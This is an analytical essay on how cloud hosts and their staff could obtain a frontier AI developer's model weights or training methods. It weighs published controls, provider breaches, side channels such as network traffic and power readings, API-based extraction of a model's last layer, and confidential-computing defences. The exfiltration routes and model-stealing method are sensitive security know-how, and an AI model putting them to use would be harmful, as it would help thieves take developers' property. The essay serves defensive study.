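That technician can open the machine and take parts away, but ordinary repair work gives him little access to the weights. The disks hold encrypted data, and the memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. To get readable weights, he would have to interfere with a running server, which takes skill and equipment, without being caught by a colleague, camera or alarm. The provider's leadership could remove most of these difficulties by choosing the staff, supplying experts and recording the visit as maintenance. In *Anthropic is (probably) not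 meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that it is extremely difficult to protect a machine's memory from someone with unlimited physical access. That describes the leadership's position well, but the leadership limits a technician's access.

A state could use any of these routes. If it recruits one technician, it faces much the same limits as a rogue employee. If it recruits several people in the right jobs, or has legal control of the company, it can do nearly everything the leadership can.

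So the number of host staff who work near the weights is a weak measure of the danger by itself. As Karnofsky pointed out in the same discussion, people can have authorised access to something and still be unable to take it away. The danger each staff member poses depends on the controls around them and on who can switch those controls off.

### The ten published controls

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed ten "notable security controls" that protect the weights. The same ten appear in its April risk update on the Mythos Preview model and, according to ai.rud.is, in its August report. The last column of the table is an inference from Anthropic's short descriptions, because the company has not explained how each control works on a host's machines.

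| Control | What it does | Does it bind the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down transfers out of sensitive environments | Partly: they can slow a host employee who has to use the metered network, but not one who controls it |
| Two-party approval | Makes a second employee approve requests for access to weights | No: it covers requests made through Anthropic's own system |
| Software allowlisting | Lets only approved programs run on employees' devices | No: it covers Anthropic's devices |
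| Hardware security keys | Make staff log in with a physical token, which defeats fake login pages | No: they protect Anthropic's accounts, and a host can work beneath those |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved, Anthropic-managed devices log in to systems that contain weights | Only at the login: it shuts out a technician's laptop, but not the hypervisor |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Block weights from being written outside Anthropic's security perimeter | Not the leadership: the host's own software enforces them |
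| Short sessions | Make holders of powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour | No: the host has its own administrator accounts |
| Network segmentation | Separates more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones | Partly: it hinders host staff who don't run the network |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual patterns | Partly: it can catch activity that shows up in Anthropic's own systems |
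| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations that come from unapproved network locations | Partly: they hinder staff who hold stolen credentials, but not those who control the network or the software that checks the rules |

Most of these controls address one kind of attack, in which an outsider tricks an employee, steals a login, moves through the network and copies the weights out. The list is sensible against that attack, and several entries would also stop a dishonest Anthropic employee. But a compute provider's hypervisor engineer already works at a layer below the systems that most of the controls protect, so he doesn't need to steal a login or ask Anthropic for approval.

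The storage restrictions show how much depends on the provider's cooperation. Anthropic says it enforces them with "cloud-native policy enforcement", which means tools built into the cloud platform. When someone tries to write the weights to an unapproved location, the provider's software checks Anthropic's rule and blocks the write. This works against an Anthropic employee with a private storage account, and probably against most of the provider's staff, but the provider wrote the software and can change it.

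None of the ten controls would reliably constrain a host whose executives had ordered a theft, and Anthropic may never have meant them to. The February report excludes sophisticated insiders. In a separate appendix on protection levels, it also keeps the old exclusion of about ten non-state groups with a state's resources, and the largest hosts could be among those groups. The ten controls are only a selection, however. Anthropic had added more than 100 new controls by May 2025, and some it has not described might apply to hosts.

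Anthropic says more about hosts in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report it published when it first applied the standard. The report says that third-party partners "must implement equivalent security controls" and names nine, including role-based access, audit logging, penetration testing, approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model, and "insider threat protections". If the hosts comply, a technician can't work unsupervised on a server running Claude. This obligation covers the rogue employee and the small group of colluders reasonably well.

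The requirement offers much less protection against the provider acting as an organisation, because the host's own management runs all nine controls. Anthropic didn't explain how it checks them or what happens if a host falls short. The insider protections may also be narrower than they sound, since a host only has to provide the equivalent of ASL-3, which doesn't cover insiders who can access systems that process weights. The February and April lists contain no similar line about partners, and it is unclear whether the requirement still stands under the rewritten policy.

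The two reports otherwise describe much the same programme. The May report highlighted four measures: limits on outgoing data, two-party approval, software allowlisting, and stricter review of changes to Anthropic's code. Most of the other controls on the February list already appeared in the May report's shorter descriptions of network, cloud and account security. The February list omits code review, but reviewing Anthropic's code would not constrain a provider, because the hypervisor is the provider's own code.

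In both reports, Anthropic sorted possible attacks into six categories, one of them physical. The May report's examples of physical attacks were office break-ins, the theft or bugging of devices, and the coercion of employees. The building protections it described were also for offices. It mentioned cloud providers under supply chain attacks, as companies an outsider might break into to reach Anthropic, so it treated them as possible victims rather than possible thieves.

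A month later, in June 2025, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* described a design that would release keys only to servers that could prove they were running approved software. Anthropic wrote that the technology for sharing encrypted memory between a server and its AI chips was not yet well established. Until it was, the company would "rely on our compute providers" for the security of the buildings and the hypervisor. Anthropic was therefore trusting the host at the two layers where a host has the most power over the weights.

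### What a limit on outgoing data can do

Anthropic considers the limit on outgoing data its most unusual control, and the arithmetic behind it is simple. If a model's weights take up *S* bytes and data can leave at *r* bits per second, copying them out takes

*t* = 8*S* / *r* seconds,

because a byte contains eight bits. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, an illustrative figure, which is 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second they leave in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 100 megabits per second the same copy takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

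An intruder who can copy the weights in 27 minutes could finish before anybody reads the first alert. If copying takes 44 hours, automated systems have time to spot the steady flow, and people have time to investigate and cut the connection. A strict bandwidth limit need not inconvenience customers much, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 megabits per second is enough for about three million tokens every second. The limit is harder to apply to everything else that leaves the environment, including logs, research data and legitimate copies of the weights being sent to another data centre.

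In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and expected to lower them until even a thief who controlled much of its system would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. Setting the limits had already forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems. It also said it might eventually need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

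The limit has weaknesses even against a remote thief. A thief could shrink the copy to a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely. Sending it out would then take 11 hours instead of 44, though the model's quality would suffer somewhat. And because identical copies of Claude run in several companies' data centres, a strict limit at one site achieves little if another site has a loose one.

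A thief inside the host has a larger advantage, because the calculation assumes that the data has to pass the point where Anthropic measures it. A remote intruder normally has no other way out, but the host owns the cables and switches and may also run the software that applies the limit. A network engineer with enough authority could raise the limit or send the data by a route that Anthropic doesn't meter. Connections inside a data centre are also far faster than the limit, and a copy sent to another of the host's machines in the same building may never cross Anthropic's boundary.

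A lone technician who carries a disk out of the building bypasses network controls, so the main obstacle is encryption. The provider's leadership can have the weights copied in readable form before the disk is removed, in which case neither network controls nor encryption helps.

### Kasten's objection

In another LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's commitments, Dave Kasten questioned whether a host could get this far and pressed Habryka to say exactly which attack he expected to succeed. Kasten agreed that cloud providers often don't offer "zero trust" arrangements, in which the customer's security doesn't depend on trusting the provider, but he thought this was already well known. He argued that security teams have many technical and organisational ways to compensate, and that Habryka had given no reason to think they were inadequate.

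As Kasten understood it, the weights ran inside a locked-down environment that received keys only when it needed them, from hardware built to protect keys. The servers were in guarded buildings designed to account for dishonest staff. The same providers also ran classified clouds for the American government, up to Top Secret level, so they presumably had some of the best insider defences anywhere. Kasten wanted to know which of these protections would fail. He said he could easily be persuaded, and he acknowledged that Amazon and Microsoft employ former government hackers who used to treat zero-trust networks as a routine obstacle.

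Habryka replied that he meant a theft ordered by a senior Amazon executive. He said nobody he had talked to in computer security thought that data in the memory of a normal cloud data centre would be safe from the executives who ran it. He accepted that a provider could build a data centre that was safe from them, and that the Top Secret cloud might be one. He also cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which set out what a provider would need for a zero-trust arrangement. He took this as a sign that the hosts didn't yet have such an arrangement, and offered to bet at two to one on what an independent expert would conclude.

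Habryka and Kasten were partly talking about different thieves. Guards, vetting and careful handling of keys are good defences against a rogue employee, and Habryka said little to show otherwise. They are poor defences against an executive who is in charge of the guards, and Kasten didn't explain how they would stop one. He suggested that Anthropic could get substantial protection by working hard to verify Amazon's internal processes, but that would help most while Amazon's leadership wanted those processes to work.

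Kasten also described the facts too optimistically for 2025. In its June post, Anthropic said it was still building the system that releases keys to verified servers, and that it was too soon to predict what designs the research would produce. It may have made a good deal of progress since. The point about classified clouds is also weaker than it looks. Only Claude Gov runs on them, and a provider with experience of them knows how to supervise staff closely but may not do so in every commercial data centre.

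Habryka's evidence also has gaps. His experts are anonymous, his reading of the paper relies partly on its tone and timing, and the one or two Anthropic employees he asked were not up to date on the subject. But he probably has the better argument on the narrow question of whether a determined leadership could get at the weights, because Anthropic itself said it relied on the hosts for the layers in question.

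Testing what a provider's insiders can reach would settle more than further argument. With a provider's cooperation, outside specialists could act as a repair technician, then a hypervisor engineer, then a team with an executive's backing, and publish how far they got in each role. Anthropic hires testers to simulate attacks on its own systems, but it has not described a test that starts inside a provider. Anthropic could also disclose who runs the key service for each cloud and what checks a server must currently pass before it receives a key.

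Contract terms would also be useful evidence, especially any right to inspect the machines without warning or to receive access logs that the host cannot alter. Such evidence would show whether a theft would need a few people or a large conspiracy, though it would not remove Habryka's doubts about a host's account of its own machines.

### The providers' record

Past failures give some idea of how far to trust providers' internal controls. The best documented is Microsoft's loss of a signing key, which lets anyone who holds it create the digital passes that Microsoft's servers accept as proof of identity. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used the stolen key to forge passes and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

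The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, published in April 2024 by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The hackers used a key from 2016 that Microsoft should already have retired, and the company still couldn't establish how they had got it. The hackers were outsiders and took email, not model weights, but the case shows that a major provider can lose one of its most sensitive keys without noticing. A developer that leaves its own keys with a provider takes that risk.

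In a second case, ProPublica reported in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (July 2025) that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands for them, but often lacked the technical skill to judge what the commands did. This was a form of two-person control, which offers little protection if the second person doesn't understand what the first is doing. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using China-based engineers for this work. ProPublica did not report that any of the engineers had stolen anything, and the systems held sensitive but unclassified data. The story therefore doesn't show that the Top Secret clouds are weak, but it does weaken Kasten's assumption that a provider with government customers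 supervises its staff well.

Employees of large technology companies have also abused their access. Google confirmed in 2010 that it had dismissed an engineer for breaking its privacy rules, after Gawker reported that he had looked into teenagers' accounts. In 2021 the news site Motherboard obtained an internal document showing that Google had dismissed dozens of employees between 2018 and 2020 for misusing tools or data, though most of the allegations concerned the company's own confidential information. Shopify, which hosts online shops, disclosed in 2020 that two support employees had taken customer records belonging to fewer than 200 merchants. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which had paid him for information about users. Twitter is not a compute provider, but the case shows that a state may pay an employee for access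 instead of trying to break in.

The 2019 Capital One breach is a weaker example of a cloud provider insider threat than people often suppose. The hacker, who took data on about 100 million Americans, had once worked for Amazon Web Services, where the bank kept the data. But she had left years earlier and had no insider access. She got in through a mistake in the bank's own setup.

Anthropic has had a related problem with suppliers. According to ai.rud.is, in April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to its models. The key let them send requests to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was reachable for roughly two weeks. They did not reach the weights, but they had turned a limited role into access that Anthropic never meant to give them. Anthropic took some time to learn of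 the breach, then contained it within 90 minutes.

There is no publicly known case of a compute provider, or anyone working for one, stealing a customer's model weights. This is moderately good evidence that rogue employees rarely succeed, because a person who steals weights for money or a cause usually has to sell or publish them, and somebody may notice. It is weaker evidence that providers don't steal weights as organisations, because copying weights leaves the original in place, the developer's logs may not record activity beneath its virtual machines, and a company that studied a stolen model in private would have no reason to share it.

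## What a provider can learn without copying the weights

A host learns about its customers even if it never accesses their weights, because it bills them, runs the network and handles support requests. Some of what it learns is about the methods behind a model, and limits on outgoing data do little to protect those because the files involved can be small. A training program of 50,000 lines takes up roughly two megabytes, so a connection that takes 44 hours to carry two terabytes of weights could carry the program in about a sixth of a second.

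Methods are also harder to protect than weights, because the same training recipe may exist in code, a design document, experiment logs and the memories of the people who ran the experiments, and a thief needs only one of these. Someone can list the ideas that failed in a half-hour conversation, which can save a rival months of experiments.

### RAND's study of how methods leak

For RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in fields such as security engineering, hardware, espionage and AI research, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco. The specialists rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for each of RAND's five attacker classes.

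The study lists 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a secret, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking access controls and bypassing them. The other five cover AI-specific attacks, human intelligence (such as bribery and extortion), unusual access to data or networks, physical access and the supply chain.

RAND's earlier work on weights supplied 38 of the 44 attack vectors. The six new ones are former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks information. A camera pointed at a whiteboard can capture a method, though it is nearly useless for stealing terabytes of weights. The specialists consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as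 the most serious threat.

The study's supply chain examples of vendors with access to information include collaboration tools such as Slack, GitHub and Notion, and cloud providers that hold research code and data. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which also hosts Claude. The study focuses mainly on the risk that an attacker compromises the vendor, and Anthropic's May 2025 report described cloud companies in much the same way.

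In the study's attacker classes, as in RAND's work on weights, insiders are the developer's own people. But the study defines theft broadly enough to include cases where someone with legitimate access to a method passes it to someone without it. On a plain reading, that would cover a host's engineer who gives a customer's method to the host's own AI researchers.

The defences come in five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. Each level's defences add to the protections for weights at the matching level. The table's last column is an inference about hosting, because RAND wrote the levels mainly for developers' own staff, offices and systems.

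| Level | Main additions to protect methods | Likely effect on what a host can learn |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Keep internal test models off the open internet; monitor important computers for attacks | Very little |
| ISL2 | Share sensitive research only with teams that need it; use encrypted channels; follow exit procedures for leavers | Fewer documents end up in shared cloud tools |
| ISL3 | Divide research into formal compartments; screen staff and watch for odd behaviour; separate networks | A support case or a stolen account exposes one area of research instead of many |
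| ISL4 | Give each compartment its own encryption keys; isolate the most sensitive work from the internet; ban outside AI coding assistants; verify hardware independently | Ordinary rented capacity becomes hard to use for the most sensitive work |
| ISL5 | Use sealed facilities and vetted staff who work in only one compartment; use separate suppliers or cloud accounts | No single host sees more than one compartment |

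Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartments the central principle and illustrate it with an invented company. A researcher who works on data asks how a money-saving training recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, which also puts it on an outside company's servers. At ISL3, she gets a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and she receives the summary on a physical drive after a security officer has checked it.

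Nobody in the RAND study seriously disputed that the top security levels would slow research, but the specialists disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. RAND leaves each developer to decide which methods to protect. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Anthropic's ASL-3 security goal refers only to weights.

### What the bill, the network and the power meter show

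The provider has to know how many chips a customer rents and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examined such records to see whether cloud companies could help governments regulate AI. It concluded that providers already collect a wide variety of data on customers' activities, could probably recognise large training runs, and could estimate how much computation a run used. Providers couldn't check the details of a run without looking directly at the customer's code or data.

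The estimate is simple. Suppose a customer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The run then takes about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb for training is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A run of this size could produce a model that uses a trillion weights per token and has trained on 52 trillion tokens, or one half as large that has trained on twice as much text. The bill alone can't distinguish them.

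A provider can infer a customer's schedule from its use of compute. A series of small jobs of increasing size suggests experiments before a big run, a large job that ends early suggests a failure, and a sudden demand for servers in many regions suggests a launch. A competitor could use this to time its own releases, but it would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model.

Network traffic reveals more of the structure. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a tool that Huawei Cloud staff and university researchers built to find out why customers' training jobs were running slowly. The platform's engineers couldn't see the customers' code or settings, so the tool uses only records of which machines exchanged data, when, and how much.

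The tool first groups together the chips that communicate with each other, since chips on different training jobs don't need to. It then works out how each job divides its work among chips. Some developers put successive layers of the model on different chips, which pass intermediate results along in small transfers of equal size. Most also run several copies of the model on different data, and these copies exchange much larger amounts at the end of each training step to stay in sync. Finally, the tool uses the gaps between transfers to reconstruct a timeline for every chip.

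Jiang and colleagues needed only one minute of records to correctly identify every job and how its work was divided, and their timelines were off by less than 0.3%. The tool has run on a commercial-scale platform since October 2024. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system at Alibaba Cloud, which looks for network faults by working out which paths a training job regularly uses. Neither company built its tool to spy on anyone, but a host can now reconstruct the outline of a customer's training run from data it already collects. The way a frontier developer divides a model among thousands of chips is itself a valuable secret.

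A host could infer more than these tools do. The traffic between copies grows with the number of weights, so it gives a second clue to the model's size. The host could combine this clue with the bill to estimate the amount of training data. The estimate would be loose because many models use only some of their weights for each token, developers can compress the traffic, and exchanges between chips inside the same machine don't pass through the switches.

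Power use shows the same rhythm. During a large run, the chips calculate together, then wait together while they exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 chip's power draw can drop by 80% almost instantly when the chip stops calculating to wait. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that the heavy calculation typically fills 55% to 80% of each cycle. A provider can therefore use a power meter to measure how long a training step takes and, from that and the number of chips, roughly estimate the computation in each step.

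In a laboratory, power use can even reveal parts of a model's architecture. *Energon* (2025) recorded the power use of an Nvidia A40 chip while it ran different language models. Each model left a distinct trace, which varied with the number of layers and of attention heads, the components that relate parts of a text to one another. The experiment used modest models on one type of chip. A frontier model runs across many chips and answers many people at once, so its traces would be much harder to read.

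Developers can hide some of these signals. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that makes chips draw extra power during the pauses. On a large cluster, this removed the training pulses completely. It was designed to protect the electricity grid, but it would also hide the pulses from somebody reading the meter. *EasyRider*'s power supply smooths the draw only on the grid's side, so a host with sensors inside the rack would still see the swings.

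Other clues are unreliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a job's number format probably can't distinguish training from ordinary use, because some developers also train large models in low precision. It also notes that a customer can split work into pieces. Spreading work across several clouds makes weights harder to guard, but it also means that no single host sees all of the developer's activity.

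### Support, stored code and chip design

The bill and the network mostly show how large a run is and how it is organised. The provider's engineers learn more about methods when the developer asks for help. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied slow training jobs at Alibaba over nine months and about 100,000 chips. Chip, network and other hardware problems accounted for only about 44% of the causes. A fault can lie anywhere from a cable to a line of the developer's code, so the engineers may need logs, settings or part of the program to find it.

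Anthropic gave a harmless example in September 2025, when it published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse. It traced one to the software that prepares programs for TPUs, Google's AI chips, and sent Google's engineers a short program that reproduced the error. The engineers could tell from the program how Claude chose among likely next words on those chips, a minor detail that Anthropic then made public anyway. A fault in an unreleased training method would be more awkward for the developer, because the most useful bug report might also explain the method.

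Careful developers can reduce a problem to a few lines of code with invented data, as Anthropic did, but that takes time while thousands of expensive chips sit idle. The provider's engineers also see successive requests, and repeated questions about one unusual operation suggest that the customer uses it heavily, even if each question reveals little.

Stored code and experiment logs would reveal far more than any support request. They can show the architecture, the training settings, how the developer prepares its data, and which experiments failed. But a provider doesn't need to read them to run a storage service, so opening them would be ordinary theft. Encrypting them with keys that the developer holds would make that theft much harder. The files' small size makes them easier to copy, but this matters only after someone has gained access.

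Joint work on chips is different because the developer shares information on purpose. In November 2024, Anthropic announced that it was working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, on future generations of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Anthropic's engineers were also writing low-level programs that control the chip directly and contributing to Neuron, the software Amazon supplies with it. Anthropic's October 2025 announcement that it could use up to a million Google TPUs was mainly about buying capacity. But engineers at the two companies also work together on software, as the episode with the faulty answers shows.

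A chip designer needs to know which calculations a customer performs most, how precise the numbers must be, how much memory each calculation needs and how often chips must exchange data. The answers hint at the model's architecture. For example, heavy traffic among all the chips at once may indicate a model with many specialised parts, only a few of which handle each token. Because a new chip takes years to design, the customer also has to describe the models it expects to train later, and a competitor can't learn those plans from any model already on sale. The designer learns little from these requirements about the customer's training data or how it rewards good answers.

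Anthropic gets faster, cheaper chips in return and may well think that worthwhile. But Amazon also trains its own models. If Anthropic's engineers improve Neuron, Amazon's researchers can use the better software without seeing Anthropic's code. No public evidence suggests that Amazon's or Google's AI researchers have received Anthropic's confidential methods through chip work. The announcements do not explain what separates those researchers from the chip teams, so outsiders can't judge how strong the barrier is.

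### What stolen weights reveal about methods

A thief who copied the weights would learn the architecture in some detail. The shapes of the weight blocks normally show the model's width, number of layers, vocabulary size and whether it has specialised parts. The program that runs the model would show most of the rest.

The weights reveal much less about training, because many different combinations of data, settings and rewards could produce similar weights. A single file wouldn't show what text the developer removed, which tasks the model practised on or what the developer tried without success. Checkpoints from different stages would help somewhat, since comparing them shows what each stage changed. The thief could also train another model on the stolen model's answers, a method called distillation, which would copy some of its ability without showing how the developer produced it.

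Outsiders have recovered a little of this without breaking in. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the last layer of several OpenAI models through the public interface (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). That layer multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a matrix *W* to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, so every set of scores is a mixture of the same *h* basic patterns. The researchers collected scores for many random prompts and counted the independent patterns, a count that stops rising at *h*, the model's width.

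The public interface returned probabilities for only the top few tokens, but it let users raise or lower the score of a chosen token. By adjusting one token after another, the researchers could work out every token's score. The same data gave them *W*, apart from a mathematical rearrangement that cannot be determined from the answers.

Recovering the whole layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, both small models. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Carlini and colleagues found only the width, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. The researchers estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but didn't do it. After they reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

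The method recovers only the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that this limit comes from how much a model's answers can reveal about earlier layers, not from researchers overlooking a better technique. A host has little need for the method anyway. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which an attacker on the same server as a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers.

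### What a six-month lead is worth

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI progress comes from better algorithms. It combines results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. It then uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability extra computing adds when the methods stay the same, and credits the remaining progress to better algorithms. By its central estimate, the computing needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year.

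If that rate is steady, a lead of *t* years is worth a factor of 6ᵗ in computing. For six months,

6^0.5 ≈ 2.4.

A company with the leader's methods could therefore do with $1 billion of computing what a rival six months behind would need about $2.4 billion to do. With equal computing, the leader's model would be about 0.15 points ahead on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

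The true figure could be very different. Ho and colleagues' estimates of yearly improvement range from none to fiftyfold, so six months of progress could be equivalent to anything from no extra computing to about seven times as much. RAND cites a slower pace, with the computing needed halving every eight months, which gives a factor of 1.7 over six months. The calculation also assumes that algorithmic improvements help equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test.

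Using the figure to value a leak also assumes that the rival knows none of the leader's recent improvements, obtains all of them, and can use them immediately. In practice, researchers publish papers, change jobs and guess at each other's methods, and a technique that suits one company's chips and data may not suit another's. A single leaked idea is also worth far less than the whole lead. If the six-month lead consisted of ten equally useful improvements, each would be worth about 9% more computing.

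Even 9% is a lot of money for a company that spends billions on training. A host wouldn't get an advantage of that size from bills and power readings, which show that a customer has become more efficient but not how. It would be more likely to get one from code, detailed support work or a helpful conversation.

### Learning that a contract permits

An engineer who opens a customer's private code and sends it to the host's AI researchers has stolen it, even though he never copied the weights. The customer can forbid this in the contract, encrypt the files and look for signs of access. Suppose another engineer is fixing a congested network and notices, as part of her job, that the customer has found a better way to divide training among its chips. A year later she joins the host's own model team and suggests something similar.

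A developer can't easily forbid the second kind of learning, because the provider needs much of the same information to run the service. Cloud contracts commonly let providers use operating data for billing, security and maintenance, and some also let them use it to improve their services. Those improvements could mean a faster network for everyone or a better training system for the provider's own models. Some technology companies also ask for a residuals clause, which lets staff use general knowledge they remember from confidential work.

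The developer could ask for narrower terms, such as a ban on the host's model team using the data, early deletion of detailed records, and a period during which support and chip engineers can't work on competing projects. Restricting the engineers' work would be unpopular with them and costly for the host. It would also conflict with the reason for working together, because the chip team needs to apply what it learns from the developer to build the developer a better chip.

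Detection is even harder, because the host's logs would show an engineer doing her normal work and the developer can't inspect the host's training code for changes afterwards. Even if it could, a match wouldn't prove copying, since two teams working on the same problem often find the same answer independently. RAND suggests giving different people slightly different versions of a recipe, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. That works for documents, but a pattern that an engineer remembers from a network graph carries no identifying mark.

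## Hardware that keeps the machine's owner out

Confidential computing removes some of a host's control over the layers beneath its customer's software. The processor isolates an area of memory that neither the hypervisor nor the host's operating system can read. This protects model weights better than it protects the developer's methods, because the host can still see the bill, the power draw and the timing of network traffic.

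Ideally, the weights would always stay encrypted. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible by allowing arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can require up to 10,000 times as much computation. Practical systems therefore decrypt the weights, but only inside hardware that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into.

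### From a sealed chip to readable weights

Engineers call the isolated area a trusted execution environment, or enclave. It can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine. The hardware also switches off the debugging tools that would let someone pause the program and inspect it. With Nvidia's AI chips, the enclave starts on the server's main processor, which must be a suitable Intel or AMD model, and extends to the AI chips over an encrypted connection.

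The weights become readable in six steps:

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses it to sign statements that anyone can check against the maker's public records.
2. When the machine starts, the chip runs only firmware that the maker has signed. The hardware then takes a digital fingerprint of each program as it loads.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one for decrypting. The hardware signs a statement that contains the fingerprints and the public key. This signed statement is the attestation.
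4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave.
6. The enclave uses its private key to recover the key to the weights, decrypts them and loads them into the AI chips.

The host carries all these messages but can't use them. If it swaps in its own software, the fingerprints change and the key server refuses the request. If it copies the key server's reply, it can't decrypt the reply because it doesn't have the private key.

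A fingerprint is the output of a hash function *H*, which turns a file of any length into a short number. Changing one character of the file changes the number completely. Many machines keep a running record *r*, which they update for each program that loads:

*r*(new) = *H*(*r*(old), *m*),

where *m* is the fingerprint of the new program. The final value depends on every program and on the order in which they loaded. A malicious program that loads late can't erase the entry that gives it away.

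### Whom the developer still has to trust

Attestation reduces the need to trust the host, but the developer has to trust the chip maker instead. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a chain in which each layer of software verifies the next, starting from a key fused into the chip. Anyone who controls the start of the chain can defeat every later check. If Nvidia signed firmware that leaked weights, by mistake or under a government's orders, the chip would run it and still pass attestation. Intel or AMD has similar control over the main processor.

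Customers have limited means of checking the firmware themselves, so they largely have to trust Nvidia on its quality. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security study of Nvidia's system, calls the system a major step forward but notes that proprietary components still hamper analysis. The study also found that the channel carrying commands to the chip encrypts the commands but leaves some of the bookkeeping data around them readable, though this does not expose any weights.

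The developer also has to trust its own code, because an attestation shows which program is running, not whether that program is safe. If a bug lets the program send decrypted weights over the network, the hardware will still attest to it. Old versions are also a risk if the key server continues to approve them, because an attacker can start a retired program with a known vulnerability, wait for it to receive the key, and then exploit the vulnerability.

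These protections work best when the chip maker and the host are different companies. Google designs its own TPUs, and Amazon designs both its Trainium chips and Nitro, the hardware and software that isolate customers on its servers. Protection based on those chips can keep out Google's or Amazon's technicians, but it is much weaker against either company acting as an organisation, because that company also creates the keys and signs the firmware. If the weights were on Nvidia chips in a Google data centre, Google's executives would need Nvidia's help, an undiscovered flaw or a physical attack to get them.

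### The design Anthropic published

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, is the most detailed public account of how a frontier developer might use this technology on rented machines. It covers the model's owner, the user who sends the model data and the provider that runs the machines, each of whom treats the other two as possible attackers. In the paper's threat model, an attacker may control every machine, network and storage system outside the enclave.

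That threat model includes a hostile host. Anthropic published the paper in June 2025, five weeks after it removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3. The paper doesn't contradict that change, because it cites RAND's strong recommendation of confidential computing for SL4 and SL5, which cover far more capable attackers than ASL-3 does.

The design keeps the trusted part small. A program called a loader runs in the enclave, where it receives encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs the model. The loader contains no secrets, so the developer and the host can both read its source code. But whoever compiles it could add code that isn't in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that always produces the same program from the same source, so that the developer and the host can each build the loader and check that their copies match.

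Security depends heavily on who runs the key server. The cloud's own key service is the most convenient, but the paper warns that "the service provider essentially has access to it" and could bypass the rules about who gets a key. A hacker who took over the developer's cloud account could also edit those rules. The developer can run its own key server elsewhere, but then has to build it securely and protect a connection across the internet. The safest option is to create and keep the keys inside the enclave, which RAND's top two security levels effectively require, but this is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage. For especially dangerous models, the paper also suggests keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

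The paper covers running a model but not training one, and it doesn't examine the connections between AI chips, so it leaves out much of what a frontier developer does. An unprotected backup of the weights would defeat the scheme. Stolen weights have some value even when encrypted, because a thief can keep them in the hope of getting the key later.

Some AI chips can't form their own enclave. For these, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching the chip to an enclave on the main processor. They concede that this approach "is not airtight", because data travels unencrypted between the chip and the enclave.

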